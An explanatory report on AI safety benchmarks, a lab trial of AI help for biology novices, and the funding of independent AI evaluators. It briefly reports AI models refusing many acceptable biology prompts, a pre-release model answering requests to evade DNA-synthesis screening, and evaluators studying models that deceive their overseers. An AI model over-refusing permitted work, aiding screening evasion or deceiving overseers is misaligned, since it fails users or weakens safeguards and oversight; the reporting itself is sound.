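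MLCommons tuned its judge to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so the judge wrongly flags many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the same bias affects the reference, which reduces the effect on grades, but some effect remains. Suppose a chatbot's true unsafe share is 1% and the reference's is 2%, which should earn a grade of Very Good. If the judge catches every unsafe answer but also flags 1% of the safe ones, the measured shares are about 2% and 3%, and the grade falls to Good. At that error rate, no chatbot that answered the prompts would earn Excellent, because that grade uses an absolute limit of 0.1%.

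A chatbot that refused every request would get a grade of "Excellent" from MLCommons, because the grade includes no penalty for being unhelpful. MLCommons does, however, forbid developers from tuning their systems to refuse whole topics from the test.

### Who took part in AILuminate, and who uses the grades

MLCommons chose to test models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of the public interest in them. Sponsors could also have their models included, so a sponsor that expected a bad grade could leave its models out. MLCommons also tested OLMo, an older open model from a nonprofit, to show how a system with less safety training would do. It publishes the grades on its website.

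The companies had no advance access to the official prompts or the judge, according to *MLCommons Announces Expansion of Industry-Leading AILuminate Benchmark* (2025), a press release in Mammoth Times. But MLCommons tested some models through their developers' own interfaces, so secret prompts passed through those companies' servers. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this as a way the test could fail.

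A company that advertises its grade must name the version of the test and describe grades from old versions as obsolete. It must also sell the same system that MLCommons tested, with the same weights, system prompt and safety features. Such a rule would have barred what Meta did with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. MLCommons can publicly correct a company that breaks the rules, or ban it permanently, though a ban matters only if customers want to see a grade. MLCommons also relies partly on companies' own declarations to detect violations.

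So far, MLCommons has made more progress with standards bodies than with customers. It released a French version of AILuminate at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons reports that two standards cite its benchmarks as examples, which is much weaker than requiring them. It is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard on AI benchmarks.

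In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme to turn the grades into a risk label for buyers, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It invited organisations to use the grades when choosing suppliers, but named no regulator or buyer that already required them. MLCommons compares its work to car safety ratings, which helped five-star cars grow from almost nothing to more than 86% of sales in one large market. Buyers don't yet recognise AILuminate the way they recognise car safety stars.

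The new programme will also offer developers practice tests to help them tune their models before an official test. This could make chatbots safer, but it gives MLCommons a problem similar to Arena's, because the developers it grades will also be its customers.

### From BIG-bench to Humanity's Last Exam

Large coalitions of authors began building tests more recently. In 2022 more than 400 researchers published BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models that Google researchers had helped organise. People submitted tasks in public and became co-authors if the organisers accepted their tasks. Later that year, other researchers picked out 23 tasks on which models had done worse than the average human rater, and found that a model asked to reason step by step beat that average on 17 of them. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its GPT-4 results because parts of it were in the training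 data.

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, used the same offer of authorship for Humanity's Last Exam, which they released in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 public questions in more than 100 subjects, from classical ballet to quantum mechanics. Every question has a short answer or a list of options, so a computer can grade it. The organisers banned questions about weapons of mass destruction, so the exam does not test dangerous knowledge.

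Contributors also competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Most accepted questions therefore earned their writers co-authorship but no prize money.

The organisers tested each question on leading models before a person reviewed it. They rejected a short-answer question if any model got it right, and a multiple-choice question if more than one did. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored and helped improve the questions, and the organisers, or reviewers they had trained, approved the final set.

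This filter made the exam hard, but it also lowered the scores of the models used as filters. Two equally good models might each solve 20% of the submitted questions, but not the same ones. If the organisers remove every question the first model solves, that model will score close to zero, while the second will still solve some. The table shows which models in the first results had served as filters.

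| Model | First score | Used as a filter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | No |
| o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | No |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | No |

The models used to filter questions scored above zero because models sometimes give a different answer on a second try. Part of o3-mini's lead over o1 may come from the filter, so the lead is weak evidence that o3-mini knew more. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

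"Humanity's Last Exam" also found that the models were badly overconfident, with a typical gap of more than 70 percentage points between their stated confidence and their accuracy. The filter exaggerates this as well, because even a model that is right nine times out of ten when it claims 90% confidence will look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong.

Scores soon rose far more than the filter could explain. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of that year. By late 2026, the commercial tester Artificial Analysis had moved the exam to its list of legacy tests, as its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page shows. Its main index now uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions.

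### How many of the answers are wrong?

Reviewers didn't have to check a contributor's full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. That was a serious weakness for questions meant to be at the limit of human knowledge, and the filter, which removed questions that models answered correctly, made it worse. Suppose people submit 100 questions, five of which have wrong answers, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 76 sound questions and leaves 19. All five faulty questions probably survive, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions would then rise from 5% to 21% before any expert sees them.

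In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, reported that published research contradicted close to 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers. The organisers responded by reviewing questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure was 25% when they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, a method they considered close to FutureHouse's.

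Phan and colleagues argue that each question needs more than one reviewer, because in several cases a reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that others had missed and that supported the official answer. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

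The first argument is good and probably explains part of the difference. The other two are harder to accept, because the organisers had told contributors that answers must be unambiguous and accepted by experts in the field. If an answer depends on an unpublished experiment, outsiders can't tell special knowledge from a mistake. The person defending the answer may also have written the question and so have an interest in keeping it.

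Even the organisers' lower figure is high. After two rounds of audits and corrections, they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam. The final audit covered 200 questions, so the true rate could reasonably be between 10% and 20%. If all the disputed answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%, and a score of 95% would suggest that the model had been trained on the exam's answers.

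### Control, correction and wear

| | MLPerf | AILuminate | Humanity's Last Exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides on the content | Members' working groups, usually with outside advisers | An open working group, by consensus | The organisers |
| Who can stop a result | The submitters by vote, or a company withdrawing its own | MLCommons, which can exclude a company | Nobody, since anyone can run the public questions |
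| Who can find errors | Rivals, who see all the code | MLCommons and its human raters | Anyone who can answer the questions |
| What keeps it useful | New tests in later rounds | Secret prompts and a moving reference | Private questions and an updated version |

MLPerf is probably the most reliable of the three tests, even though it gives the companies under test the most formal power, because they check one another and the facts are easy to establish. AILuminate has no equivalent check. Anyone can join its working group for free, but one of its three chairs, Peter Mattson, works at Google, whose models it grades. A rival that suspected the secret judge of favouring Google's models couldn't inspect it. Ghosh and colleagues do publish a long list of ways the test could fail, including remedies they didn't adopt, which is more than most test builders offer. MLCommons could go further by releasing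 retired prompts with the judge's verdicts, so that outsiders could look for mistakes without spoiling the current test.

The many contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could defend their own questions but had no vote on the final selection. AI companies had no veto. Because the questions were public, outsiders could challenge the answers within months, much sooner than FrontierMath's errors came to light.

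Public questions are more exposed to contamination, so the organisers kept a held-out set and later collected a second one from people who had missed the first deadline. They also promised HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting and extending. Corrections make the test more accurate, but new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless somebody retests the old models.

Artificial Analysis reuses the exam's original text-only multiple-choice questions in a separate index, where a model may decline to answer. The questions can therefore test whether a model declines instead of guessing, even after scores on the exam have stopped being informative.

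## Outside tests of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

The Center for AI Safety worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent pandemics, on a test of knowledge that could help someone misuse a virus. AI models now beat every virologist who has taken it. But in a laboratory study of 153 beginners, those with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without it. AI companies have to consider both results when they decide on safeguards.

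### Questions about failed experiments

For the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research and asked for problems from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. As SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions, of which 322 survived. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of virologists as 57.)

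The questions cover standard methods that have legitimate uses but could also help someone cause harm. SecureBio left out the most hazardous material, so a high score is evidence of useful knowledge but not of the ability to make a weapon.

To set a baseline, SecureBio gave virologists only questions in areas they had named as their own strengths. They averaged 22.1%.

| Model | VCT score | Virologists it beat |
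| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release (April 2026) | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, before release (late 2026) | About 61% | – |

The experts' score looks low partly because the test gives credit only for picking out all the correct options. If each question had five statements to judge, an expert who was right about each one 74% of the time would get 22% of the questions fully right, and a model that was right 91% of the time would get about 62%. The model would still be better, but by 17 percentage points on each statement rather than the roughly 40 points between their scores.

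The answers are also the consensus of a few virologists, while each expert in the baseline worked alone. SecureBio thinks the models do well because they have absorbed the views of many specialists. Open Philanthropy has paid for a comparison with experts working in groups, which would be a fairer test of whether a model can give better answers than the staff of a good laboratory.

The latest scores leave out questions that a model refused to answer. This makes sense for measuring what a model knows, but it can produce odd results. On a related SecureBio test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 had one of the best scores after refusing more than 90% of the questions. Developers also report scores on different versions of the test. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the text questions from a 279-question version, on which experts scored 21.1%.

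Publishing the questions would expose them to contamination, as with any benchmark. It could also be dangerous, because the virologists chose problems they thought people were most likely to fail without experienced help, and a public answer key would supply some of that help. SecureBio bars companies from training on its tests, withholds the answers to its private ones, and regularly uses held-out questions to check for contamination.

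As with FrontierMath, secrecy makes errors harder for outsiders to find. SecureBio has noticed a few cases where models consistently disagree with its answers. It has also built a second version of the test that is harder to solve by shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably don't explain its result.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do hands-on laboratory work. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The team recruited 153 people, mainly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All participants spent four hours learning to use AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the models and the internet, and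 the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks used harmless substitutes to imitate steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and assessors didn't know which group each result came from. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

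| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value (one-sided) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The third result is significant at the usual 0.05 level, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests. It comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether AI helped, and a two-sided test would give a P value about twice as high. It also compares only people who attended regularly. Others may have stopped coming because their work was going badly, so this comparison is less reliable than one of all participants.

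Other secondary results also favored the AI group. It did better on four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none.

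The trial was too small to settle the main question, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At the completion rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which in a group of 77 would have meant nine or ten people finishing instead of five. The results make a dramatic benefit from those models unlikely, but there could easily be a smaller one that would still worry a government.

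### Who paid, and what the companies supplied

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The Forum is an association of AI companies, so the industry helped fund a study that found its products gave beginners little help. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues write that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

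A funder on that board could in principle have argued against publishing an alarming result, but the random draw, blind assessment and registered outcome would have made it harder for one to produce this result. The researchers have also published their analysis code.

Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped design or run the study. Participants used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. The companies presumably had to agree to this, since Anthropic, for example, lifts these restrictions only for users it has vetted.

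SecureBio's staff also helped with the trial, and Jasper Götting, who led the work on VCT, sat on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough sessions. One of the trial's two senior authors, Luca Righetti, worked at METR. Overlapping groups of people produced the alarming test and the more reassuring trial, so the researchers' sympathies probably don't explain why their results differed.

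### Why a good answer may not help

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on biology problems they could solve at a computer, including VCT questions. It reports that access to AI made them 4.16 times as accurate. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high, so the 4.16 figure appears to be an odds ratio. The gain is still large, and it often brought the beginners close to expert level or beyond it.

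Beginners can evidently get good answers from a model when somebody gives them the question. In the laboratory, they also had to notice that something was wrong, work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer. The experts who wrote the VCT questions had already done the first two. The computer study had one exception, which fits this explanation. On a set of longer virology tasks, beginners with AI did no better than those without it.

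The participants' behaviour in the trial also supports this. About two thirds of VCT questions include an image, but 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image. For the DNA task, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the other group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a skilled person's hands are doing.

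SecureBio reasonably argues, in reply to part of this, that a model can teach a beginner the basics and that VCT covers the problems where the beginner is then likely to get stuck. Someone with a year might reach those problems more often than students did in eight weeks. But Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and let them do the steps separately, which made the work easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing.

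The trial's result is also specific to the models participants used. They began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 17 points higher than o3 on VCT, but VCT was a poor guide to laboratory results in 2025 and may not be a much better one now. A stronger reason to doubt that the result still holds is that better models could fix some of the failures, such as wrong sequences. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems already make fewer of these errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. Beginners have also had more than a year to get better at using AI. Finding out how much has changed would take another trial, preferably a larger one.

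A trial with beginners also can't show how much AI helps trained people. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, the model's answers tended to cover dangerous subjects in general terms but leave out practical details. SecureBio thought this probably limited how much the model could help novices, but that an experienced person might still learn which obstacles mattered and where to look next.

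### How companies use the results

Companies tighten safeguards before they have proof that a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would give people significant help with biological weapons. The evidence included a virology test with images, Anthropic's own trials, and reviews by experts. The safeguards include classifiers, rewards for people who report ways around them, and contractors who watch forums and black markets for such methods.

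Under that rule, a high score on VCT makes it harder to rule out danger, but a trial that would probably miss a doubling of the odds doesn't make it much easier. This is a defensible way to treat a risk of mass deaths, though a company that adds safeguards because of written tests may then find it hard to justify removing them.

Models also refuse some legitimate requests. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts, including some that SecureBio thinks models should refuse and others it thinks they should answer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the acceptable prompts in October, then about 57% in early November. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, because the results that companies publish at launch don't show such changes.

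VCT was one of the three most common benchmarks in the biology tests that companies reported, according to Epoch AI. Benchmarks made up about 40% of these tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic has publicly cited VCT as evidence of risk, noting that Claude went from below the expert baseline to well above it within a year. Each company also had other evidence, so this doesn't show that VCT determined any company's decisions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for what companies should disclose about such tests, to make their reasoning easier to follow. Its authors include staff from SecureBio and METR.

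The clearest case of an outside biology test changing a safeguard is SecureBio's test of an OpenAI model. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With the classifiers turned off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, while earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied a new version on 6 November that refused every request, and released the model on 17 November.

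The full product, with its classifiers on, refused these requests throughout, so ordinary customers probably never received answers to them. But the classifiers can fail, and some vetted users work without them. SecureBio found that a second layer of protection was missing, and OpenAI fixed this before release.

Governments have used the test results mainly as evidence that the risk deserves attention. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the British government published before Hong and colleagues published their trial, said that leading models outperform experts at virology and laboratory troubleshooting, the skills that VCT tests. According to a company profile on the jobs site Simplify, the European Commission chose SecureBio in February 2026 to develop biology tests. If so, SecureBio would have a more direct role than supplying results for governments to cite.

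### SecureBio's terms with Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic named SecureBio as one of the evaluators it was working with, alongside the consulting firm Accenture and METR's embedded team. SecureBio has also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

Most of what is publicly known about SecureBio's terms comes from its general rules. It accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of an assessment but not from others, and promises to disclose which. Payment can't depend on the result. A company sees the report in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it can't have a finding removed for being unfavourable. If SecureBio removes something, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions. It also withholds biological details that could help someone cause harm, so a report may be incomplete even if the company requested no changes.

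These rules protect what SecureBio can say about a model once it has access, but they don't require Anthropic to give SecureBio access to every model. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had outsiders review other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. Anthropic relied heavily on the judgment of a few experts it had chosen when it concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon.

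## How independent measurers are paid

SecureBio lets some AI companies cover the cost of testing their models. METR takes no money from them, Epoch AI does paid projects for several, and Chatbot Arena became a venture-backed company. Each arrangement makes the measurer depend on its funders. Some of the largest donors to AI safety own or have owned shares in Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, so donations no longer seem like the option with the fewest conflicts of interest.

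### Epoch AI's donors, clients and investments

Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more and gives the amount for all but one. The largest, $22.7 million, came in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. That grant makes up 45% of the money listed since 2022.

| Donor | Listed total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million | 95.6% |
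| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Four others | $565,000 | 1.1% |

The missing amount is what Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems. It would have to exceed $3 million to bring Coefficient's share below 90%, which would be a lot for a pilot. Coefficient's share would still be about 92% without the October grant, so that grant isn't the cause of the concentration.

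Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is lower, because Epoch also earns fees, though it doesn't disclose the amounts. Its clients and partners include OpenAI (which paid for FrontierMath), Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It has also worked for the investors Bridgewater and Sequoia, the British government, the European AI Office, and METR, which commissioned a software engineering benchmark from it in 2025.

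Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients, and spends any profit mainly on public research. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI, another nonprofit that works with frontier developers, gives the same reason for charging them. This is a fair point against METR's approach. A measurer that refuses fees has no customer to please, but its donors pay for work that helps some of the richest companies in the world.

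Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It says any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. That makes sense as insurance, because an AI boom would give Epoch more to study and probably force it to pay more for staff. But Epoch sells research to investors, and optimistic findings about AI progress could in principle raise the value of the shares it holds, though the effect of any one report is probably tiny. Epoch could remove most of the doubt by naming the stocks, particularly since Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate.

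### What METR and AVERI will accept

METR names its main donors but does not disclose how much each gave. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

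METR has tightened its rule on donations from people who work at AI companies. It was once open to gifts from ordinary employees, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told the news site Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said it had usually been stricter in practice and had turned down some donations to protect its impartiality (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). By December, METR's *Why donate?* ruled out any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. Many of these employees are about to become much richer, so the rule could cost METR a lot of money.

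Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to work out how outside audits of AI companies should operate. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, towards a goal of $13 million for 14 staff over two years. The full budget comes to about $460,000 per person per year.

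AVERI accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier companies, but not from executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "would love to see more accountability". He may well be right, and METR's ban excludes such people along with those who want a friendly evaluator. AVERI also has less need for a strict rule, because it mainly studies how audits should work and doesn't plan to become a regular auditor. If it became one, a donor with a large holding of Anthropic shares would have much the same financial interest in the outcome as an executive.

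In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that no donor supplies a majority of AVERI's funding. Its donors include Coefficient and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could benefit if audits became common. AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered such credits.

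### What free tokens are worth

Free tokens are a payment in kind. METR doesn't publish the value of the tokens it receives, but Epoch's test on unsolved Erdős problems gives some idea of the cost. The test has 68 problems and uses up to $300 of computing per problem for each model, so testing five models could cost as much as $102,000. Running one such test a month could cost over $1.2 million a year.

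METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company withdrew them after an unfavourable report, METR would lose its free means of testing that company's models, and some of its other work would slow down while it found the money to buy access to the public ones.

A donor could remove this pressure by paying for the tokens. Coefficient gave Epoch $600,000 for computing in July 2026, enough for about six tests the size of the Erdős one. The EU's code of practice instead requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Kahn. A company can't easily present free access as a favour when it has agreed to provide it, although this access wouldn't cover METR's other research.

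### Apollo Research and the return of the paying client

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them, began under a nonprofit sponsor. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC*, 2026). It expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm, so investors didn't get donor-funded work for free.

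The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round. Apollo didn't announce how much it had raised or how much AI companies pay for its evaluations. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research.

Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put Apollo's mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was the first mission director. If the board grows to six, it will have two. Apollo didn't say whether a mission director could block a decision the other directors supported.

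Apollo now also sells software for monitoring AI agents that write code, and is first targeting the companies most advanced in building or using such agents. It may also evaluate some of these companies' models. A separate team builds the software, and this separation should protect individual evaluators from sales pressure. But Apollo's investors own a share of the whole business, and Apollo could lose a software customer over a harsh evaluation.

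Financial auditing had this problem on a large scale. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They add that, according to research on auditing, financial dependence systematically biases results in management's favour. Nobody has shown that this has happened at Apollo, but outsiders could more easily judge the risk if Apollo published what share of its income came from each AI company.

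Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many other clients, so it needs Anthropic's fees less than a small testing firm would. It still has a reason to want the contract renewed.

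### The Anthropic shares behind the donations

According to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple were also early investors in Anthropic. The best evidence about their shares is a New York Times article from 19 November 2026, quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). According to the article, they moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

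Other accounts give more detail but are weaker evidence. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts the stake at $500 million when the couple transferred it. Bass (2026) wrote on X in September that Good Ventures Foundation held the shares, that they were worth more than $7.7 billion and that they made up most of its portfolio. The Times article does not confirm the holder's name or the amount.

It matters which nonprofit holds the shares because Good Ventures, the couple's main foundation, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. If Good Ventures holds them, a rise in Anthropic's value gives Coefficient more to distribute. If another nonprofit does, the effect depends on what that nonprofit funds. In both cases, the transfer addressed the couple's personal profit, which was never the main problem for an evaluator that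 depends on their grants.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff to disclose close relationships that could affect a grant and bars them from trading securities on a restricted list. The policy's public summary doesn't mention the main problem, which is the shares that Coefficient's donors own.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another donor with a connection to Anthropic. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His own donation and the fund's grants make up about 2.5% of the money on Epoch's list.

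Much larger sums may be on the way. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer estimated that this promise was worth $37.8 billion in February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that it was worth $112 billion at the price of the November offering. Epoch's $22.7 million grant is about a five-thousandth of that. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Pollard gives, into a public benefit fund.

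Most of this money hasn't reached any measurer, and many employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. But according to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has already pointed out the problem that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to review the company. OpenAI raises a similar problem, because the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year and shares several of Coefficient's interests.

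The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes that funding for outside scrutiny will rise and fall with the value of AI companies. A crash would then shrink evaluators' budgets just as struggling companies had more reason to cut corners. The conclusion is more a forecast than a description, since most of Coefficient's past giving came from a Facebook fortune.

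Grants can be erratic even without a crash. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Nonprofits often record a grant for several years in the year they receive it, so the drop doesn't prove that a donor stopped funding Redwood. In November 2025 Coefficient awarded Redwood $36.6 million, more than twelve times Redwood's 2024 spending.

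### Does METR depend on Anthropic's success?

Bass argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic because METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did, and he describes METR as "on Anthropic's payroll". METR takes no money from Anthropic, so this is false if he means it literally. His claim about METR's donors is also doubtful, because METR doesn't list Coefficient or Good Ventures among them. Open Philanthropy's grants to METR's parent organisation date from 2022. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is highly critical of the field's funding, credits METR with deliberately moving away from this source.

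The charge fits Epoch much better, because Coefficient supplied nearly all of Epoch's listed donations. Bass chose METR because Anthropic's chief executive had proposed it as an evaluator.

METR's list of donors doesn't fully answer Bass, though. It ends with "many others" and gives no amounts, so outsiders can't do the calculation for METR that they can do for Epoch. It also includes pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and the German organisation Effektiv Spenden, whose donors METR doesn't name. Transformer expects Anthropic employees to give some of their money to Longview. METR's ban, as METR words it for donors, doesn't clearly cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers later choose METR, because the employee hasn't directed the donation.

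Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, probably helps fund METR, but he isn't the investor Bass had in mind. METR acknowledges support recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists a $548,000 grant from Tallinn in 2025, including matching money. The site marks the entry as needing attention, so the amount may be wrong.

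Even where the connection exists, it gives a measurer only a weak reason to soften a particular report. If Bass is right about the $7.7 billion and the foundation gives away 10% of its holdings each year, an Epoch report that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, or $150 billion, would reduce the foundation's yearly giving by $77 million. Epoch's October grant is about 1.1% of the $2 billion that Coefficient expects to give in 2026, so Epoch's share of the loss would be a little under $900,000 a year. That is a significant sum, but very few reports could reduce a company's value by that much.

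Donors have much more influence over which organisations exist. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises this concern about an AI company's employees becoming the main funders of its overseers. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Many people at Anthropic and Coefficient have ties to it.) If groups that are comfortable with the company get grants and its harshest critics don't, findings can favour the company without any donor asking for that.

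The evidence for such selection is thin so far. Holly Elmore, who runs a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The founder of Coordinal Research, whose request for $1 million Coefficient declined, described the field as having "effectively one big funder". Both have a reason to complain, and funders turn down applicants for many reasons. But founders who need Coefficient's money are unlikely to complain, so there would be few public complaints even if the problem were common.

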